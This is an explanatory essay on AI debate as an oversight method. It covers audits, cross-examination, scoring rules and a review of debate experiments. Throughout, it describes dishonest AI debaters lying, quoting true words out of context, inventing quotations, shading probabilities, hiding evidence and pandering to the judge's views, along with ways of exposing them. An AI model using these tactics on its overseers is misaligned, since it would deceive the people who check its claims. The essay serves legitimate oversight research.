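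Reversing the verdict may be too small a penalty. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and two truthful debaters score a half each. Compared with being honest, Alice gains a half if her lie succeeds and loses a half if an audit reverses her win, so audits must reach more than half of all debates to deter her. If the rules assign her the false answer, she expects to lose by being honest, so reversing her win leaves her no worse off than honesty would have and doesn't deter her from lying.

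Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose that they catch a lie with probability *d* and wrongly convict an honest debater with probability *f*, at the same cost *L*. The condition becomes

*q* > *g* / (*d* × *g* + (*d* − *f*) × *L*).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, *d* is 90% and *f* is 10%, the required audit rate rises from 10% to about 12%. If the auditors are guessing, *d* equals *f* and the required rate is 1/*d*, which is at least 100%, so even auditing every claim would not make honesty the better strategy.

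Delayed audits work for forecasts if the developer can delay the reward or correct it later. But acting on a forecast can prevent the audit. If an AI system predicts that a bridge will collapse within a year and the city closes the bridge, nobody finds out whether it would have collapsed under traffic.

### Questioning separate copies

Police question suspects in separate rooms because people who invent a story often invent different versions of it. With AI systems, a developer can go further and question several copies of the same suspect. Barnes and colleagues made this part of their debate rules, in a procedure they call *cross-examination*:

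1. When Alice makes a statement, the developer saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, Bob can put a question to that copy, which knows nothing of what has happened since.
3. Bob can quote the question and the answer to the judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that deleting the earlier messages from a language model's input has the same effect as keeping a separate copy.

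Barnes and colleagues introduced the procedure because dishonest debaters kept changing what their words meant. For example, Alice might claim that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, it contains two primes, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, it contains only one prime, 7. Alice wants to choose a meaning after seeing which part Bob attacks. Her saved copy has to choose without knowing which part he will attack, and Bob then attacks whichever part the answer makes false.

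In theory, this makes debate much more powerful. Suppose that a map has 2^100 regions and a short formula determines which of them share a border. Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The full colouring would be too long for anyone to write down. This problem is in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, the limit for ordinary debate.

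Without cross-examination, Alice could make up colours as the debate went along. To prevent this, Bob names two neighbouring regions, and the judge asks one copy of Alice for the first colour and another copy for the second. Neither copy knows which region the other was asked about. If Alice has a fixed colouring in mind and it contains a clash, Bob can point the judge to it. If her copies improvise, Bob can ask several of them about the same region until two disagree. Alice is therefore held to a single colouring, even though nobody writes it out. Barnes and colleagues apply this idea to a computation whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read, and prove that perfect debaters can settle every problem in NEXP.

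Such a result means that the answer is right if both sides play perfectly, but the judge may be unable to confirm it, as *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains in its definition of reaching a complexity class. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that debaters with realistic computing power fall far short of NEXP. With such debaters, the judge could trust only conclusions with proofs short enough for the debaters to produce and the judge to check, possibly using random numbers.

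Cross-examination makes lying harder for a debater who has to invent a lot. At coin 15, Alice has to invent only one word. Every copy of her says "heads", so Bob gains nothing by asking a thousand of them. Consistent answers would have exposed her in the map example, because the judge could see that two neighbouring colours matched, but the judge can't check her claim about the coin.

Bob could try to catch Alice out by asking about the rest of the room. But she has been there too, so she can describe the lamp, the floor and the scratch on coin 14 exactly as they are. She has to change only one word of the true story. If the story required ten made-up details, each with four equally likely versions, two people inventing them separately would agree on all ten less than once in a million attempts. Two copies of one AI model may agree far more often, because whatever leads one copy to invent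 a detail is likely to lead the other to invent the same one.

The procedure can also hurt an honest debater. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer suits it best. If an honest debater's copies make a mistake 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers contains a mistake, so the judge needs to know how many times the question was asked.

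Even a debater who never says anything false has some freedom to slant her figures. Holland and colleagues study cross-examination in which the judge tests a disputed probability against fresh samples from an oracle. The test has to ignore very small differences, so Alice can shade every figure slightly in one direction and still win. They show that the amount she conveys this way about a matter the judge never asked about can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for a slant that persists over many rounds.

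### Taking agreed claims as true

Barnes and colleagues say judges should accept whatever both debaters accept, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. They argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under that assumption, perfect players will be honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge would have handled two liars. They say they haven't worked out how the assumption affects training, when both debaters may still be dishonest.

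Agreement between the debaters is good evidence for a claim when one of them would know if the claim were false, would benefit from saying so, and could win the dispute that followed. All three conditions hold for any claim about a pixel in the photograph game, but any of them can fail in other debates.

The debaters are often copies of one model, so if one misremembers a date, the other probably does too. They may also both prefer the same falsehood. Two drivers who blame each other for a collision might both tell the insurer that the road was icy, since ice makes each look less careless. AI debaters might both prefer whatever the judge likes to hear. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) let models choose sides on subjective questions, and they tended to choose the side that matched the judge's described outlook over the one that matched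 their own earlier answers.

An honest debater may also let a false claim stand because disputing it is risky. If Bob has a 90% chance of winning when he concedes a false objection from Alice, but an 80% chance when that objection decides the debate, he does better to concede it. Barnes and colleagues recognised this problem and said that their instructions to judges about conceded objections were probably wrong. The problem is worse with uncheckable claims, since Bob is unlikely to win a dispute about one.

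Another idea is to make the debaters less opposed by rewarding both when both seem honest. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected this. The judge has no independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling matching lies.

### Scoring stated probabilities

Under a simple judging rule, an honest debater can lose for admitting uncertainty. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

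Their solution is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule scores a debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The table applies this rule to a hundred claims of this kind.

| Outcome | Number of claims | Dishonest debater's lead on each | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
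| The claim is true | 98 | ln 0.9999 − ln 0.98 = +0.0201 | +1.97 |
| The claim is false | 2 | ln 0.0001 − ln 0.02 = −5.30 | −10.60 |

The dishonest debater scores slightly higher on 98 claims but much lower on two, and finishes 8.63 points behind. Developers therefore have to train debaters to maximise their average score, because training them to maximise their number of wins would still reward the exaggeration.

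Debaters may also need to say how their uncertainties are connected. Suppose Alice's argument rests on claims A and B, and Bob knows that one of them is false but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, he seems to allow that both might be true. Barnes and Christiano let him say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. If the judge's opinion replaces the outcome, debaters learn to predict the judge, as in the prover-estimator game. Occasional outcomes are enough if debaters care only about their score, because unscored claims don't affect it. They may not be enough if debaters also gain from persuading the judge. Suppose Alice assigns 99.99% probability to a claim she knows is false. If the truth comes out, she scores 9.21 points less than if she had been honest. If persuading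 the judge is worth one point to her, then under the audit condition the truth must come out more than 9.8% of the time.

### Admitting ignorance

For coin 15, the best available answer may be that the debate can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues want debaters to defend any plea of ignorance, and they give the example of a board game in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the game will last too long for the debate to resolve. She then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. Her plea of ignorance is justified unless Bob wins within 100 moves.

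A similar test works for facts. Suppose Alice says that nobody can show the judge how coin 15 landed. Bob can refute her by producing a photograph. If he has none, the judge leaves the question open, which teaches the judge nothing about the coin but avoids a guess. Irving and colleagues write that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

Bob can refute Alice's plea of ignorance only if he has the evidence. If Alice holds the only photograph and it proves her wrong, she can hide it, plead ignorance and avoid losing.

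The reward for a successful plea also matters. Suppose that a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and a plea that the judge accepts scores 0.7, with the other 0.3 going to the opponent. Any debater with less than a 70% chance of winning would rather plead ignorance, if the judge is sure to accept the plea. In an even contest, both debaters would race to plead first. A low enough reward removes the race, but a debater who is certain to lose will still plead if the reward is above zero.

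The judge's standard of proof is harder to set. Someone can doubt almost any photograph, so a judge who demands certainty will accept every plea of ignorance. But if the judge rejects every such plea, they must again guess about the coin. Developers could try different standards on questions that debaters are known to be able to settle, and count how often a debater wins by pleading ignorance. This test would only detect standards that make such pleas too easy to win.

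### Accepting only what passes checks

All of these remedies leave some room for a good speaker to sway the judge. To try to prevent this, Zhang and colleagues proposed a running score in September 2026 for reviewing an AI system's claim. Only passed checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim, raise the score. Clarifying questions may guide the reviewer but don't raise the score.

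Their main example is a conference timetable. The AI system claims that the timetable has no conflicts, and the reviewer draws one requirement at random from a complete list. Suppose the requirement is that a speaker called Lee must be free for both of Lee's sessions. If the records show one session running from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails and the reviewer rejects the timetable, however well the system explains the overlap.

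The protocol also allows for careless reviewers. Let *b* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let *r* be the lowest chance that the reviewer carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − *r* × (1 − *b*).

For a timetable with 100 requirements, *b* is 0.99. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.991, and the timetable must pass 332 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. A reviewer with time for only 20 checks would have to reject even a perfect timetable to keep the risk that low.

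Some tasks have much better checks. To test whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. An incorrect product passes with probability at most one half, so five tests with new random lists reduce the risk to at most 1 in 32. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume for a human reviewer, the bound rises to 3.3%. Each test covers the whole table, whereas checking one timetable requirement leaves the other 99 unchecked.

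All of this requires records to check claims against. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks whose evidence is unavailable, and they note that a rejection may mean only that the reviewer ran out of time. They suggest that the software could report the reason for a rejection, so that users don't mistake an unproven claim for a false one.

### Matching the remedy to the fact

The table sorts facts by what a judge could still find out about them. A fact can change rows, for example when someone deletes a record or opens a locked room.

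| Kind of fact | Example | What can help an honest debater win | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | What an email says | Revealing the passage on challenge, quotations, random checks against the records | The record is false, or the judge can't open it |
| Repeatable | Whether a program sorts lists correctly | Running it again on inputs that the judge or the opponent chooses | The judge tries only the liar's examples |
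| Future | Whether a bridge will collapse this year | Stated probabilities with a scoring rule, delayed audits | The reward can't wait, or acting on the answer hides the outcome |
| Private | How a coin landed in a room that is usually locked | Occasional audits with a large penalty, clues from the surroundings, cross-examination if the lie needs many details | Nobody will ever open the room, and the lie is short |
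| Lost | How a coin landed before someone picked it up | Surviving traces that would differ if the fact were different | No trace survives, so an honest debater can only admit that the judge can't know |

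## Experiments in which quoted evidence could be trusted

Most early debate experiments dealt with recorded facts, which an honest debater can prove by showing the record. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers hid a picture or a story from the judge and let the debaters show small pieces of it that the judge knew to be genuine. The AI models in these experiments are now long out of date, but the experiments are the historical basis for the claim that debate helps a weak judge find the truth.

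### A handful of pixels

Irving and colleagues ran their digit trial on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to name a digit from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

They then let two debaters, who could see the whole image, choose the pixels:

1. One debater claims the true digit and the other claims a false one.
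2. They take turns revealing one inked pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
3. The judge scores the two claimed digits on those pixels alone, and the higher score wins.

A search program played both sides. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to see which ones worked. It played nine games for every image, one for each false digit the dishonest side could claim, and the image counted as a win for the honest side only if that side won all nine.

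| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain with four pixels, and about half of it with six, depended on making the liar commit to a digit. If the liar has said that a 4 is a 9, the honest debater needs only pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without a commitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar, so the same pixels have to rule out nine digits. The honest debater also did better moving second. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

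The liar could only put a false label on the image and choose which true pixels to show. The experiment therefore measures how often a liar can mislead a judge by selecting true evidence when an opponent is also selecting. With six pixels, the liar misled the judge on about one image in nine.

### Judges with a few minutes to read

Later experiments replaced the image with a story. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of which are old science-fiction stories. Readers with plenty of time can answer the hard questions, but most readers given only 45 seconds get them wrong.

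In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three excerpts from the story the question was about. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could open the story during that time. Clicking an excerpt took them to its place in the text.

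On the largest group of questions, about half of the set, judges were right 68.0% of the time when they had only the story, 73.3% when they also had the excerpts, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well. The excerpts helped a little, but adding the arguments didn't help further. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Judges were also more likely to choose the answer with more excerpts supporting it, by about four percentage points for each extra excerpt.

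The two writers in this study never replied to each other, which might be why the arguments didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. After the second round, judges were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments. When the payments made abstaining more attractive, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

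One example from the experiments shows how a genuine excerpt can support a false answer. The question is what an alien ship mainly wants, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quotes a real line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. He adds that bounty hunters typically make this demand. His opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

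No excerpt can prove that a word is missing from a story. But the first writer could look for a line about bounty hunters, and since he shows none, the judge has some reason to believe the opponent, as in the trial over damages.

### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's student debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew those words were in the story. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

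The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote as much as two debaters combined. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 25. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some of the questions were flawed.

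The debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0, and debaters quoted slightly less per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent doesn't refute it, so debaters need to quote less. If so, the ability to quote helped the judge even when debaters didn't use it, as the option to reveal a pixel did in the game with the cat and the dog.

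They repeated the experiment with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, in place of the human experts. Debate no longer had an advantage, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

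Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and AI models also served as judges.

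| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In consultancy, a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, because half of the consultants defend the right answer. The AI judge was right 54% of the time, which is hardly better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* objects that it forces experts to defend answers they might never have given. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive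 Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

The last column of the table gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the consultant's design. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%, although the 60% comes from a separate set of questions. It raised the AI judge's accuracy from 48% to 76%. The same model scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate made up more than half of the accuracy lost by not reading it.

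Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI experts were. More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. In a debate, extra skill helped whoever was defending the right answer more than it helped the opponent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) reports results consistent with the debate finding, but notes that the earlier studies tested only a few models.

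An experiment at Anthropic gave less clear evidence on this point. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used versions of the company's Claude 2 model as debaters and judge. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's. On 500 test questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time at first and 77.7% after training on the correct answers to other questions. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, so debate added roughly 6 points before training and 11 after. The judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' skill.

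### Why the stories gave different results

Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from arguments about QuALITY stories, but a year later Michael and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate on the same kind of question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the difference: their debates could go on longer, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't open the story.

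Khan and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first two explanations. Human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they read a finished transcript, and AI judges did best after only one or two rounds. The most likely explanation is therefore that the judges couldn't read the story. Without the text, a judge depends entirely on what the debaters show, whereas five minutes of searching it may be enough to find the decisive passage unaided.

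The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared excerpts plus arguments with excerpts alone. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and never had people judge from the two sides' quotations without the arguments, so their result is compatible with that of Parrish and colleagues. Debate may have helped mainly by making two opposed readers search the story for evidence, and the judges might have done as well with that evidence alone.

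*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* interprets the hidden-story results similarly. Since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. Finding evidence is useful when the record is too long to read, but it can't be done without a record.

### Taking the quotation check away

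The most direct test of how much trusted evidence matters is to run the debate without it. Khan and colleagues did this in two ways, both with AI judges.

The quotation tool is a simple program that searches the story for the exact words a debater has put between markers, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds those words and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

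Khan and colleagues compared debates made of quotations alone, arguments alone, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers explain that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

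This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that people gained from excerpts but not from arguments. It also fits the prediction, from the reasoning about coin 15, that talk is useless against an informed and able liar. The models of 2024 were not such liars. They often gave up when they had to defend a false answer, even when instructed not to concede, so an experiment with them could overstate what an honest debater can achieve by argument alone.

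In the other test, the researchers took finished debates on 150 questions and either removed the labels from one side's verified quotations or relabelled those quotations as unverified. At first this made no difference, because the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to stress the labels, the judge's accuracy was high when the liar's quotations had been relabelled and low when the honest debater's had been.

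When the labels on quotations were changed but the words of the debates stayed the same, a judge who had learned to rely on the labels turned against an honest debater whose genuine quotations were mislabeled. The judge cannot see the story and has no other way to tell a real quotation from an invented one, so whoever controls the checker can decide the debate. Innocent mistakes can have the same effect. Radhakrishnan's checker rejected any quotation that failed its strict matching test, even if the debater had made a harmless copying error.

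Debaters invented quotations often enough that Khan and colleagues looked for them, counting a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and shared no phrase with the story. Weaker debaters, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, invented more quotations than GPT-4-Turbo did, and stronger debaters generally used more verified quotations. This could reflect more accurate copying as much as greater honesty, since a debater gains nothing from a fake quotation that the checker exposes.

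Neither test settles how human judges would do if they couldn't verify quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations, which suggests that they would judge much less accurately without verification. But none of these experiments gave human judges quotations that might be false. Nor did anyone train debaters in a setting where forged quotations could pass as real, which is where a skilled liar would probably use them most.

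### True words in the wrong place

A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. If the story contains the line "'The captain is dead,' he lied," a debater can quote "The captain is dead" and Khan and colleagues' checker will mark it as verified. The checker also ignores punctuation, so if a character asks, "She took the money?", a debater could quote "She took the money." and that would be marked as verified too.

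In a debate the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence, but in a consultancy nobody will unless the judge asks the right question. The errors reflect this difference. Michael and colleagues read through the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in each format and found that in 52% of those on consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs. They observe that a judge who has seen no contrary evidence can't tell whether the consultant is honest or is hiding it.

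The honest debater's poor choice of evidence contributed to 46% of judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues'. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Judges in that study were also overconfident, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

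Both groups take the honest debaters' mistakes as a hopeful sign, because better debaters should make fewer of them. That seems reasonable, but better debaters will also choose better lies, and Michael and colleagues concede that their participants may have missed a winning dishonest strategy.

### Answers that no line of the story states

Some errors had a different cause. In 26% of the wrong verdicts on debates, Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to show with quotations, and in 14% that it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so the difficulty of quoting evidence for the right answer contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates.

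The researchers had kept that share small by using only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous. They also chose fiction, partly so that judges couldn't know the answers already. Nothing outside a fictional text can make it wrong, so if the story says that the ship landed on the Moon, then it did. A real ship's log can be wrong, so an authentic quotation from it would show only what somebody wrote.

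These experiments suggest that when a trusted record contains the answer but is too long for the judge to read, two opposed debaters can find the relevant parts and expose each other's misleading selections, and a judge who sees only those parts will usually choose correctly. Kenton and colleagues called this arrangement artificial and went on to test debate without a hidden article.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could "simply create an alternative narrative" in which it is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect useful forms of debate to rest on trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. They also expect stronger models to have knowledge from training that they can't easily cite. A debater relying on such knowledge may be right but have nothing to quote.

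## Experiments in which the judge had no source to consult

Without a trusted record, a judge has only what the debaters say and what the judge already knows. Researchers have run debates like this since 2019, and the results have been much more mixed than in the hidden-story experiments. Some judges improved by more than ten percentage points, while others did no better than chance. Much seems to depend on whether the judge lacked facts or reasoning ability.

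### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried debates about hidden texts but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because their concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes on a debate. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

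The team chose puzzles that smart judges would often get wrong and debaters would reliably get right. It dropped the slinky question because nobody could explain the videos.

That was a sensible way to study explanations, but it removed the kind of claim that causes trouble when a judge lacks facts. A judge who can watch a trustworthy video or test a slinky doesn't need the debate. A judge who can do neither hears one debater report what happens and the other give a plausible reason why it can't, and the false answer may well come with the better explanation. The results therefore apply to judges who struggle with the reasoning, but are weak evidence about judges who are missing an observation.

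Arguments in these experiments could still depend on outside facts. Barnes and Christiano published an honest argument about a puzzle involving three icebergs, laid out as a tree of smaller claims. According to a note beside it, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular step, because the argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available.

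Barnes and Christiano's distinction between step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data applies here. A mechanic who can tell from an engine's sound that a bearing has worn out is generalising. The mechanic may be right nearly every time, but can only argue that engines that sound like this one usually have a worn bearing, and a judge who has never heard those engines can't check that.

Debate is a method for verifying step-by-step reasoning. For knowledge that comes from data, Barnes and Christiano thought developers would need some other reason to trust what a model had learned. They expected machine-learning experiments or theory to be more useful here than further debates between people. The slinky example is the same kind of case as the mechanic's bearing.

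### The same debaters with and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see an article. Five had no article and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength took turns as judge. These models are all long out of date, but few other studies have tested the same debaters both with and without a source hidden from the judge.

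Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who simply answers the question alone. When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When there wasn't one, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden article |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
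| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

This makes sense if debaters help mainly by supplying quotations. Every judge did even better when it could read the article itself than when the article was hidden.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI expert choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. On the tasks with no article, the expert chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who heard only from that expert was about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones.

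To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which their best judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from a set of logic puzzles built from simple statements such as "Fae is a cat". In eleven of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions:

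| Cause of the wrong verdict on TruthfulQA | Debates |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 6 |
| Poor debating by the honest side | 2 |
| Inattentive judge | 2 |
| Logical error by the judge | 1 |
| Nobody could decide without verified outside information | 1 |

Only one failure in 24 was due purely to a missing fact. This does not show that missing facts are rare in practice, because benchmark questions have published answers and a language model has usually read a good deal about the subject. Questions about what happened on a company's servers last night would probably give very different results.

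In one of the study's consultancies, the judge rejected an unsupported claim. The consultant had to argue that an AI program first beat a professional at the board game Go in 1996. The judge asked for the program's name, the player's name and a source. The consultant then claimed more vaguely that a program called Handtalk had won at some point in the 1990s, and never named an opponent. The judge noticed the change and correctly chose 2016.

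Asking for details is a good habit, but it worked here because the liar was clumsy. A better liar would have named a player, a city and a newspaper. Someone who really had watched an obscure match in 1996 might also have forgotten the details, and this judge would have rejected their true account. The judge also had an advantage because it was the same model as the consultant, and its first question mentioned AlphaGo, the program that won in 2016.

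### Code, logic and mathematics in full view

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, is a much cleaner test of weak reasoning, because it withholds no information from the judge. A stronger model proposes a solution to a problem. The same model, acting as a critic, states whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The problems are 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. A capable enough judge could check any of the solutions by working through the problem.

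In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The table shows how much more accurate each judge was after a debate than after a consultancy in which the proposer alone defended its solution.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 10.8 |
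| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 119 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 745 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 975 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 988 | 0.6 (not significant) |

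Debate helped in five of the eight rows. On code and visual puzzles, its main effect was to stop judges from accepting wrong solutions. For example, the critic might offer an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with it.

According to the May paper, this works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's statement. The judges that gained nothing on code tended to summarise the critic instead. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of cases with one.

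There also seems to be a minimum ability below which a judge can't use a debate. Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, gained nothing on code or mathematics, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it did try to check. The minimum varies with the subject, since gpt-oss-20B improved on mathematics but not on code. Both the minimum and the two conditions are little more than reasonable hypotheses, because only a handful of model pairs were tested.

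Some of debate's gain over consultancy comes from the choice of consultancy as the baseline. Elasky and colleagues also report a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy. Debate beat consultancy in that row only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helps in four of the eight rows.

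A commenter made the more basic objection that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a false answer. Elasky and colleagues accept the point. Their judges faced honest mistakes but no deliberate lies. The judges also did badly when the critic was mistaken. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop probably reflects harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly just follow the critic.

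Even a capable judge can't check Bob's statement at coin 15. The judge can only summarise it or take his word for it, as the judges that gained nothing did.

### When two expert models disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are much less impressed with debate. They share the earlier worry that hiding documents from the judge is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability, and argue that most of debate's successes come from experiments that did this.

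The criticism is largely fair for work before 2026, and Kenton and colleagues' results support it. The gains on code and visual puzzles are an exception, because the judges in those experiments could see everything. Hiding a document from the judge is still a reasonable way to study situations in which an AI system has seen records that its supervisor hasn't.

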